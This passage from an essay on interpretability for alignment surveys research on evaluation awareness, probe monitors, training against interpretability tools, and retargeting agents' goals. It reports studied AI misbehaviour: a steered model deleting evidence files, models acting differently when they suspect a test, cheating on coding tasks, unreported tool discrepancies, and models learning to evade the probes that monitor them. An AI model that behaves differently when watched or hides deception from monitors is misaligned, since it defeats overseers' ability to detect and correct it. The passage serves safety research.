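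| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned before steering | Misaligned with the most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the scenarios staged to tempt the model, it worked for a company that had been passing its own techniques to students. Company emails revealed that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model refused without mentioning a test, but when steered, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. An unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal.

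In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team presents this case as an example for the field to follow. On its account, Anthropic's ability to evaluate a leading model had broken, and interpretability researchers fixed it. That is a little generous, because the 8–9% came from the most effective of 14 vectors, and most of the others produced rates of 5% or less. With only 100 prompts, 8% is also compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%. The experiment is good evidence that *r* was above zero, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of *r*.

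The two companies also describe the model's motive differently. Google DeepMind's team wrote that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of strategic deception and suggested that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own aims, which fits Anthropic's reading better. Awareness also did not account for all the improvement, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the staged temptations and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering.

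### Why two sentences beat an SAE

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* reports that the most effective steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. This surprised the team at Google DeepMind, who would have predicted a year earlier that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. They now think SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset about it.

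A vector made from a pair of contrasting prompts directly encodes the distinction researchers want. SAE training doesn't guarantee a single feature for "somebody is testing me", and some of Anthropic's ten features represented only related ideas, such as fantasy, living in a dream, and tests sent by fate or God.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary. Some vectors may therefore have steered the model more strongly than others. In longer automated audits, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers had also decided to concentrate on evaluation awareness partly because of the SAE.

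### Could the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

A steered model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests, since any strong push on its activations might damage its judgement. To check this, Anthropic's researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The model's awareness of being tested fell less than with the chosen features, and it took no misaligned actions. This control is a weaker check for the prompt-pair vectors, because their lengths were different.

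A vector might also contain some misalignment along with the idea of a test, so that subtracting it changes the model's values as well as its beliefs. The team at Google DeepMind raised this possibility but doubted that it explained the result. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, which counts against it. The financial-crimes test also counts against it, because the model seldom mentioned a test there and the same steering led to no crimes. If the vectors made the model worse in general, it should have behaved worse there too, unless those scenarios were less tempting.

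The researchers also looked for the connection without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the four features they had first noticed predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would behave well. The features seem to somewhat influence ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between answers.

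Steering against awareness is most useful at levels 4 to 6 of Martin's ladder. At levels 4 and 5, staged situations can expose a model like Helper, and steering can keep those situations convincing. At level 6, steering could also help with Planner, if the scene includes the opportunity Planner is waiting for. At level 7, models hide from such tools, so researchers could not be sure they were subtracting the right thing.

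### Unspoken awareness in later models

Steering gives an estimate of *r*. To estimate *s*, researchers have to detect suspicions that the model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA, the tool that describes activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

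Anthropic reports signs of awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It found such signs in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would do damage while coding, for instance by deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%. Awareness can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

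Nobody can look up what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed when the belief ought to change.

- They compared tests with real use. Of 50 internal coding sessions, the NLA flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations. Taking that 4% as background noise, readings were above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
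- They steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness. The readings rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
- They made prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

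The percentages are still hard to interpret on their own. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts, since *1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05*. The readings can also be too low. In the blackmail test, they showed awareness less often than the model's own words did, because few of the sampled tokens came from the model's remark about a test. The researchers recommend using the readings to compare evaluations, not to measure how strongly a model suspects a test.

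A black-box alternative that takes less work is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. The question may prompt the model to work out something it had not detected earlier, and the answer is useful only if the model is honest. The second reason matters little if alignment is easy and a great deal if it is harder.

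More realistic prompts are another black-box remedy. But Google DeepMind's team expects them to become very difficult to write, because models can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most cheap ways of producing tests.

### What system cards contain in late 2026

Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release evaluation, and several of its later cards include them. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has one section on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and another on suppressing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, reports that in behavioural audits, activations alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, the model mentioned a test in about 1%, and another 9.4% were unclear.

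A related concern is that models may be aware of a grader during training. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model had a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of cheating. Almost none of this awareness appeared in its words. It affected how the model presented its work, but not the code.

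Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts its white-box analyses under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a check for deliberate underperformance. The analyses are meant to help readers decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. The card also rates the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make evidence from activations more valuable.

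By November, Anthropic was scoring awareness more systematically. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked the model's awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

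The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. Awareness could make the model's choice better or worse than it would otherwise have been. Readers therefore learn something about *s* but not the gap between *m* and *r*, which determines how much to discount the results.

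The day before, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), had roughly measured that gap in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it required no access to the model's internals.

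However, prompts can raise a model's suspicion more easily than they can remove it. Telling a model in one line that it is in a test gives a fair estimate of *m*. A line that says the scene is real might only make a wary model more suspicious, so estimating *r* still requires steering or a very convincing scene.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Two older ideas on Nanda's longlist would make evidence from a model's internals part of everyday oversight. The first is to reward a model for reaching the right answer in the right way. A model can get the right answer by luck, by cheating or by guessing what the grader wanted, and a grader who sees only the answer rewards all of these equally.

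In one small example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and tracing how SAE features contributed to the output supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A grader could mark the sum right and the report of the tool's output wrong just by comparing that output with the reply, and the internal evidence mainly explained why the two differed.

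In another test, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but it did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers edited these descriptions to describe a penalty for even numbers, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, so the reward was a cause of the behaviour. Black-box methods would also have found this, because the model always gave an odd number when the prompt didn't include the line about rewards.

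Internal evidence would be more useful on tasks whose answers the overseer can't check and whose prompts contain no obvious clue. Such tasks become a problem from level 4 up, though internal evidence is helpful but not essential until level 6. But rewarding a model for good reasons means using internal evidence in training, which may teach the model to disguise its reasons.

### Evidence at each step of a chain

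The second idea, "informed oversight", applies to recursive oversight, in which people use one model to help them judge a more capable one, then use that model to help judge the next. Each overseer is less capable than the model it judges, and a flaw that one overseer misses can affect all later judgements. Informed oversight would give the overseer at every step some of the information available to the model it judges, including evidence from that model's activations.

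Small improvements add up in such a chain. Suppose the overseer has a 5% chance, an invented figure, of approving a seriously flawed model at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If internal evidence cut the chance at each step to 2.5%, the chance over ten steps would fall to about 22%.

This assumes the mistakes are independent. If a kind of flaw doesn't show up in activations, the tool will miss it at every step, and ten checks will be little better than one. The overseer must also be able to use the tool's evidence, which the AI investigator in *AuditBench* often failed to do. This use of interpretability fits levels 5 and 6, where AI models do much of the overseeing and people can't easily check the result.

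### Probes that watch for misuse

Once a model is in use, its developers need a monitor that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation. Probes use far less than a separate monitoring model. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, a probe takes about 10,000 operations per token, while a monitoring model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4 billion, or 400,000 times as many.

Using little compute matters because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, then out of a million requests it would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A flag alone wouldn't justify refusing a request, but a larger model could now read only the flagged requests, about 1% of the traffic, instead of all of it.

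Simple probes have performed well compared with more elaborate ones. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team expected probes built from SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. In one study, SAE features did make a better detector of personal information, though not on English-only data.

Probes that monitor for misuse are still useful at levels 1 to 3, where the model has no reason to work against them. Detecting a model's own deception is harder. Google DeepMind's team describes a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such thoughts but miss strategic deception, the kind that matters from level 6 up.

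## Can interpretability tools be used in training without breaking them?

Detecting deception with a probe doesn't make a model less deceptive. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues more generally that if people look inside a moderately capable system and learn that it is planning to kill them, they still don't know how to build a more capable system that isn't. Developers could get more out of an interpretability tool by using it in training to keep the model from learning to deceive. But once a model is trained against the tool's readings, the tool may stop measuring deception, and then auditors can't rely on it either.

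### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a probe gives each activation *a* a score *p(a)* from 0 to 1 for how deceptive the model's processing looks. Developers can add the score to the loss:

*total loss = task loss + λ · p(a)*

Here *λ* sets how much the score counts. If *λ* is 2 and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls by 1.6. The score drops if the deceptive processing stops, but also if it continues and the probe no longer detects it. The loss is the same in both cases, so training against a detector can stop it from detecting the behaviour without removing the behaviour.

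*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's version of the argument, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" because it ruins the tools developers need to notice misbehaviour.

The discussion group behind *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* disagreed about this risk. Nanda wanted to keep the tools for auditing finished models, while others wanted to use them early enough that training never produces a model that is good at deceiving.

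The second plan depends on timing. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the proposer of a related method, who hoped to make a model robustly safe before it learned to deceive and thought it would be "game-over" after that.

### What happened when researchers tried it

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested such penalties on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two complied with harmful requests, and a third often contradicted its own beliefs under pressure from the prompt. The alignment signal came entirely from probes, and a second loss term kept each model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

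With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. This is the failure Yudkowsky described. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. In the third model, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with sets of them, without any loss of general ability.

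The honesty-trained model gave sensible answers. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, it challenged the premise. However, a probe that penalises bad answers doesn't specify what a good answer is, and the models trained to be harmless explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as the name of a dish. Many other answers broke down into disrupted text.

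The researchers then trained new probes from scratch on the finished models and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad example above a random good one. AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and for dishonesty it stayed at about 0.99. The models therefore still represented harmful and dishonest text in a way that probes could detect. But the test examples came from existing datasets, so the result doesn't show that a probe would detect a model's own hidden intentions.

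This partly contradicts Nanda's guess in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that regularly retraining the probe would make the method work better but leave the models hard to probe. The method did work better, but the models remained easy to probe. Nanda also told a reader that anyone who keeps retraining a probe and training against it will eventually lose the ability to probe. Experiments on a few small models can't rule this out.

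Whether training breaks a probe also depends on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that existing probes remained usable after training on preferences between answers, but that models partly evaded them after supervised fine-tuning. In both cases, newly trained probes were highly accurate.

Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that training doesn't directly change the activations the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own factual errors. The frozen copy processed the corrections, and the probes' scores served as rewards. Over 300 training steps, this cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for an AI grader with web search.

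They report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The original model already achieved a reduction of roughly 30% with the same monitor and its own inserted corrections. The reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations, although Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change this.

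Byrnes thinks that training language models on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, but he describes a different kind of system that might avoid the problem. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward signal. On his account, the signal changes what people want, while their beliefs adjust separately to what they observe, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. He warns that it can still do so indirectly. Language models also don't keep beliefs and desires separate in this way.

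### Steering what a model learns from flawed data

Nanda expects these techniques to work best when a model could learn either of two lessons from the same data. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, could teach it to give bad medical advice or to be malicious in general, which is emergent misalignment. A technique that favours the narrow lesson doesn't have to be unbreakable. If *B* is the extra effort that training needs to get around the technique, and *N* is the extra effort it needs to learn the narrow lesson, the technique holds as long as

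*B > N*

If the data can be fitted only by breaking the technique, *N* is in effect infinite and the technique eventually fails.

Researchers introduced two such techniques in 2025. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If the concept lies along a direction *d* of length 1, CAFT replaces each activation *a* with

*a′ = a − (a · d) d*

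Later layers then receive no signal along *d*, so strengthening a malicious persona in that direction can't make the training answers more likely, and the model has to fit the data another way.

Preventative steering does the opposite. It adds the vector *v* for the unwanted trait during training,

*a′ = a + α v*

and developers stop adding it when training ends. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the model then has no need to shift along that direction itself in order to fit the data. If bad data would push a model three units towards malice, and the steering already supplies three units, the weights can stay where they are. Without the steering, the finished model should have roughly its original character.

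Nanda, who worked on CAFT, wrote that it "seems to somewhat work". Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that enough training pressure breaks all interventions of this kind, and it is most optimistic about those that only nudge a model from one solution to another. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that such interventions also make the model worse at learning the narrow behaviour it is being trained on. This is a problem when developers want the model to learn that behaviour, though not when the behaviour is writing insecure code.

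Both techniques also have a black-box alternative called inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad trait in the training prompt instead of adding it to the activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this is simpler to implement than either, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says developers already use it for frontier models. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still showed misalignment under some harmless prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Preventative steering works on much the same principle, so models trained with it also need to be tested for misalignment under harmless prompts.

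### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, wants to apply this kind of control to every training example. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, compares ordinary training to selective breeding and his programme, "intentional design", to genetic engineering. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea. It announced the programme alongside a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

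McGrath's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To see both lessons, Goodfire computes for each SAE feature *i*

*sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ · (dᵢ · g)*

where *fᵢ* is how active the feature is, *dᵢ* is its direction and *g* is the gradient at that token. The features with large scores are the ones the text would change most. A developer, or an AI model following written principles, could then keep the maths and reject the pirate.

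McGrath writes that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to express what the data teaches. He says other algorithms succeed by "not fighting backprop", meaning they don't oppose what training teaches. He also says that rewards from a frozen copy of the model have kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But he acknowledges that Goodfire's techniques have so far shaped only relatively simple behaviours, and that the labels on a model's parts may go out of date as it trains. The "better data" alternative would also solve his example, using paired examples with and without pirate talk.

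In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader argued that choosing among labelled parts of a gradient is safe only if developers can identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Goodfire's results on hallucinations are some evidence that such training need not fail, but they come from a model that had no incentive to hide its mistakes.

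### Keeping one tool out of training

Training against an audit tool could reduce the number of models with hidden goals and still make a released model more likely to have one, if the tool then misses more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 training runs produce a model with a hidden goal. An audit catches 16 of them, so developers release 84 models, of which 4 (4.8%) have a hidden goal. If developers train against the audit tool, perhaps only 10 runs produce such a model, but the tool now catches just 2 of them. Developers then release 98 models, of which 8 (8.2%) have a hidden goal.

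If a second tool that wasn't used in training still caught 80% of the bad models, only 2 of 92 released models (2.2%) would be bad. McGrath proposes dividing tools this way, using ones that take little compute, such as SAEs, for training and slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that do interpretability research, for audits. He concedes that this split is hypothetical and that tools with shared assumptions about how models store information could fail together.

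Nanda is also hopeful that some tools would survive, since training might break linear probes but leave non-linear probes or activation oracles intact. In February 2026 he thought interpretability had not yet proved useful as a final test, because its role in system cards was still experimental. Anthropic has relied on it more heavily in later cards, so losing it as a final test would now matter more.

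A reader of Nanda's essay worried that companies would adopt a technique that seemed to stop reward hacking unless somebody had already shown that it hides the problem, even if they had no independent detector to check. Nanda thought the difficulty of changing a company's training systems would delay this, but another reader guessed that adding a probe's score to the rewards would take a few days at most.

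### Easy, intermediate and hard worlds

If alignment is easy, developers have simpler ways to get the same result. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen compared training against updated probes with ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers. The probes did better when examples were scarce, but with 5,000 pairs the two methods were about equal. Using probes in training would then mostly save data or grading costs, as with the hallucination rewards.

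Training against an interpretability tool is most valuable in intermediate worlds, especially around level 6 of Martin's ladder. There, a model may give good answers only because it knows it is in training, and more examples of good answers don't distinguish it from an honest model. Nanda thinks access to a model's internals may make it easier for developers to specify what they want in such cases, for example that the model acted for the right reasons. The model is also not yet good at hiding, so modest training pressure could be enough to make honesty easier to learn than deception. Unlike an audit, training against the tool offers a way to fix the problem, so people can remove a larger share of the risk.

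In a hard world, both of Yudkowsky's points apply in full. Audits reveal problems that nobody can fix, so developers are tempted to train against the audit tools. The models are capable enough that this training teaches them to hide their goals better instead of improving those goals. The tools' readings might also have been the best evidence for halting development. If a company trains its model until the readings look clean, the model may still be dangerous, but the company can no longer use the readings to convince anyone to halt.

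## Could a model's goal be found inside it and replaced?

Training a model against an interpretability tool may only teach it to hide its goals. A more direct approach would be to find the goal inside the model and overwrite it.

John Wentworth, who had disagreed with Martin about how to rank alignment techniques, proposed this strategy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "Just Retarget the Search". He noticed that people often described a complicated scheme for training a safe model, then added that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the scheme and align the model directly.

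### What the proposal assumes

A satnav can find a route to any address, and changing the address doesn't affect how it searches. Wentworth hoped that advanced AI models would work similarly. Developers would look inside the model for the process it uses to search for plans, and for its own concept of something they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". They would then rewire the search process to look for plans that achieve what the user intends.

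This requires four things:

- The model contains a general search process, which can look for ways to reach many different goals.
- It stores the goal separately from the search, so that developers can change one without damaging the other.
- It has a concept of what the developers want.
- The developers can recognise that concept among all the others.

Wentworth expects a suitable concept to exist because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which holds that very different minds settle on the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. His example in *The Plan* (2025) is a gas in a box. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about how each molecule is moving, so soon only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up using those three quantities. Human wishes are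 much harder to summarize than a gas, and Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values".

He listed other difficulties himself. Developers would probably have to build the goal out of the model's concepts, because they wouldn't find it ready-made. They might also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, to keep a misaligned model from developing before they intervene. He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

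### Swapping a goal on a grid

Suppose an agent moves around a grid of five columns and five rows, and its goal is to reach a square *g*. For each possible move, it gives the square *s* where it would land the value

*V(s, g) = −(columns between s and g + rows between s and g)*

and it picks the move with the highest value. Say it starts in column 2, row 2, and *g* is column 5, row 2. Moving right has a value of −2 and every other move −4, so the agent goes right. If someone changes *g* to column 2, row 5, moving up has a value of −2 and the other moves −4, so it goes up. The change works from every other square too, because the agent calculates the values afresh each time. Two new numbers have redirected it completely.

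A second agent makes the same moves as the first did originally (if the first breaks ties by moving sideways), but it has no *g*, only a learned habit for each square. In columns 1 to 4 it goes right, and in column 5 it goes up or down to row 2 and stops. To make it take the shortest route to column 2, row 5 from every square, someone would have to change 19 of its 25 habits. If they found and changed only the five habits in column 2, the agent would reach the new goal from columns 1 and 2 but still go to the old one from columns 3 to 5. A test that always started in column 1 would miss this failure.

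### The maze experiment

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to change a real network's target. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini's team used three distances in each maze, such as the number of steps to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

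About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) were active where the cheese was. When the researchers raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a different place, the network often went towards that place, even when there was cheese elsewhere.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for each step on the direct path to it. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is only about 1.3%, although the network could still recover from a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also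 have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

It is also doubtful that the edit changed a goal. The 11 channels mainly represent where the cheese is, so editing them is like giving a cheese-seeker the wrong directions. In a related test, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the network's response to the cheese from its activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The difference between a false belief and a new goal would matter a great deal in a more capable model. If developers made a power-seeking model believe that helping people was the best way to gain power, it would help people only while it believed this.

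### Planning in Sokoban and chess

The maze network may head for whatever attracts it, without searching for a plan. Better evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game. Their probes could predict from the activations for each square which way the network would later push a box off that square. Together the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped any that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in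 *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found plans in a similar network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Some channels represent pushing a box in a particular direction, and some weights extend a route one square at a time. Erasing what the 59 planning channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. By editing the channels for box movements, the researchers changed the network's action in 86.3% of attempts. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

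Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for an AI that learns to pursue goals by internal reasoning. This supports Wentworth's assumption that training can produce a search process. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Jenner and others report evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

But Wentworth also needs the goal to be separate from the search, and the Sokoban network is less encouraging on this point. The researchers changed its plans but not its goal. That goal, getting boxes onto targets, seems to be built into the search, since some of the network's weights start a route wherever they detect a box or a target. The network favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it stores that preference as a value. Someone could perhaps send a box to the wrong square by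 faking a target there, much as Mini's team faked the cheese, but making the network keep boxes away from targets would probably mean rebuilding part of the search.

### A direct attempt to change an agent's goals

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a test of Wentworth's idea in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. The player fights monsters, gathers materials and makes tools, so an agent could have many different goals that use the same skills. The agent was a 5-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

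Probes on the agent's activations could predict, for example, which item it would gather next. But probes given only the game state did equally well, so there was no sign that the agent represented a goal of its own. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned did not change what it pursued.

Changing the agent's weights worked better. The post retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained version. But the post found no general planner to redirect. According to the post, these weights probably hold reflexes that favor certain actions in certain situations.

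So a small edit can have a large effect even if the agent has no separate goal. The method also needs a copy of the agent already trained on the new goal, so developers would still have to specify what they want through rewards, which is the step retargeting is meant to avoid.

### Changing a planned rhyme in Claude

The nearest experiment on a large language model is the one in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it". In the NLA's description of the plan, the researchers also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the resulting steering vector *Δ* to change the activation *h* at the line break:

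*h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖*

Here *α* is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original activation, *h*. When *α* was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have mattered more at a different layer or been spread over several tokens, or that the tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly.

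Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit made the model write a chosen word but fail at the rhyme that the word was supposed to complete. It did not give the model a new task. The researchers also knew what kind of plan to expect and where to look for it, and the plan mattered for only one line. A goal like Planner's would have to influence a model over months of work, and nobody knows which layer or token would contain it. The researchers' other edit, which changed the numbers that Claude expected a reward for, was more relevant to goals. But like the maze edit, it seems to have changed a belief about how to get the reward without changing the interest in rewards.

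### Keeping only the world-model

Another proposal doesn't require finding the old goal. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) suggests that researchers focus on a model's world-model, the part that represents what exists and how it behaves. Developers could then define a reward in terms of what the world-model represents as happening, instead of what a camera records or a user reports, and retrain the model on that reward. They could also keep only the world-model and train a new decision-maker on top of it. If they understood search well enough, they might write the decision-maker by hand.

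For the second agent on the grid, the developers would do this by keeping its map, deleting all 25 habits and adding the formula for *V* with a goal they chose. Deleting the habits would also remove the old goal.

The post argues that a world-model should be easier to read than goals or habits. Many parts of an AI system have to look things up in the world-model, so its contents should be in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world-model at once, whereas they would have to decipher habits one by one.

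Evidence from existing models is less favourable, as the post acknowledges. After researchers edited a language model's stored facts to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but did not mention it when writing about Rome. If the model drew on a single store of facts, the edit should have changed what it wrote about both. According to the post, such a store probably becomes useful only in more capable systems, and researchers may also have failed to recognise it in current ones.

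In the Sokoban network, some of the knowledge about where a push will move a box is in the same weights that extend its plans, so it would be hard to remove the planner and keep that knowledge. But this was a small network trained on a single game, and a general-purpose model might store its knowledge and its planner more separately.

A handwritten search would also need good shortcuts, because ten options at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ possible plans. The original model may have been efficient because of the discarded habits.

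### Would a capable model have a clean search?

The comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* were also mainly about shortcuts. One reader pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the work would be coming up with them. If the model's habits still produce plans that serve the old goal, changing how it chooses between them may achieve little.

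Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised ways of judging which moves are likely to win. Somebody could change its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, but its methods of judging a position would be useless for that. A model retargeted to human values might similarly pursue them much less competently than its rivals pursue the goals they were trained on.

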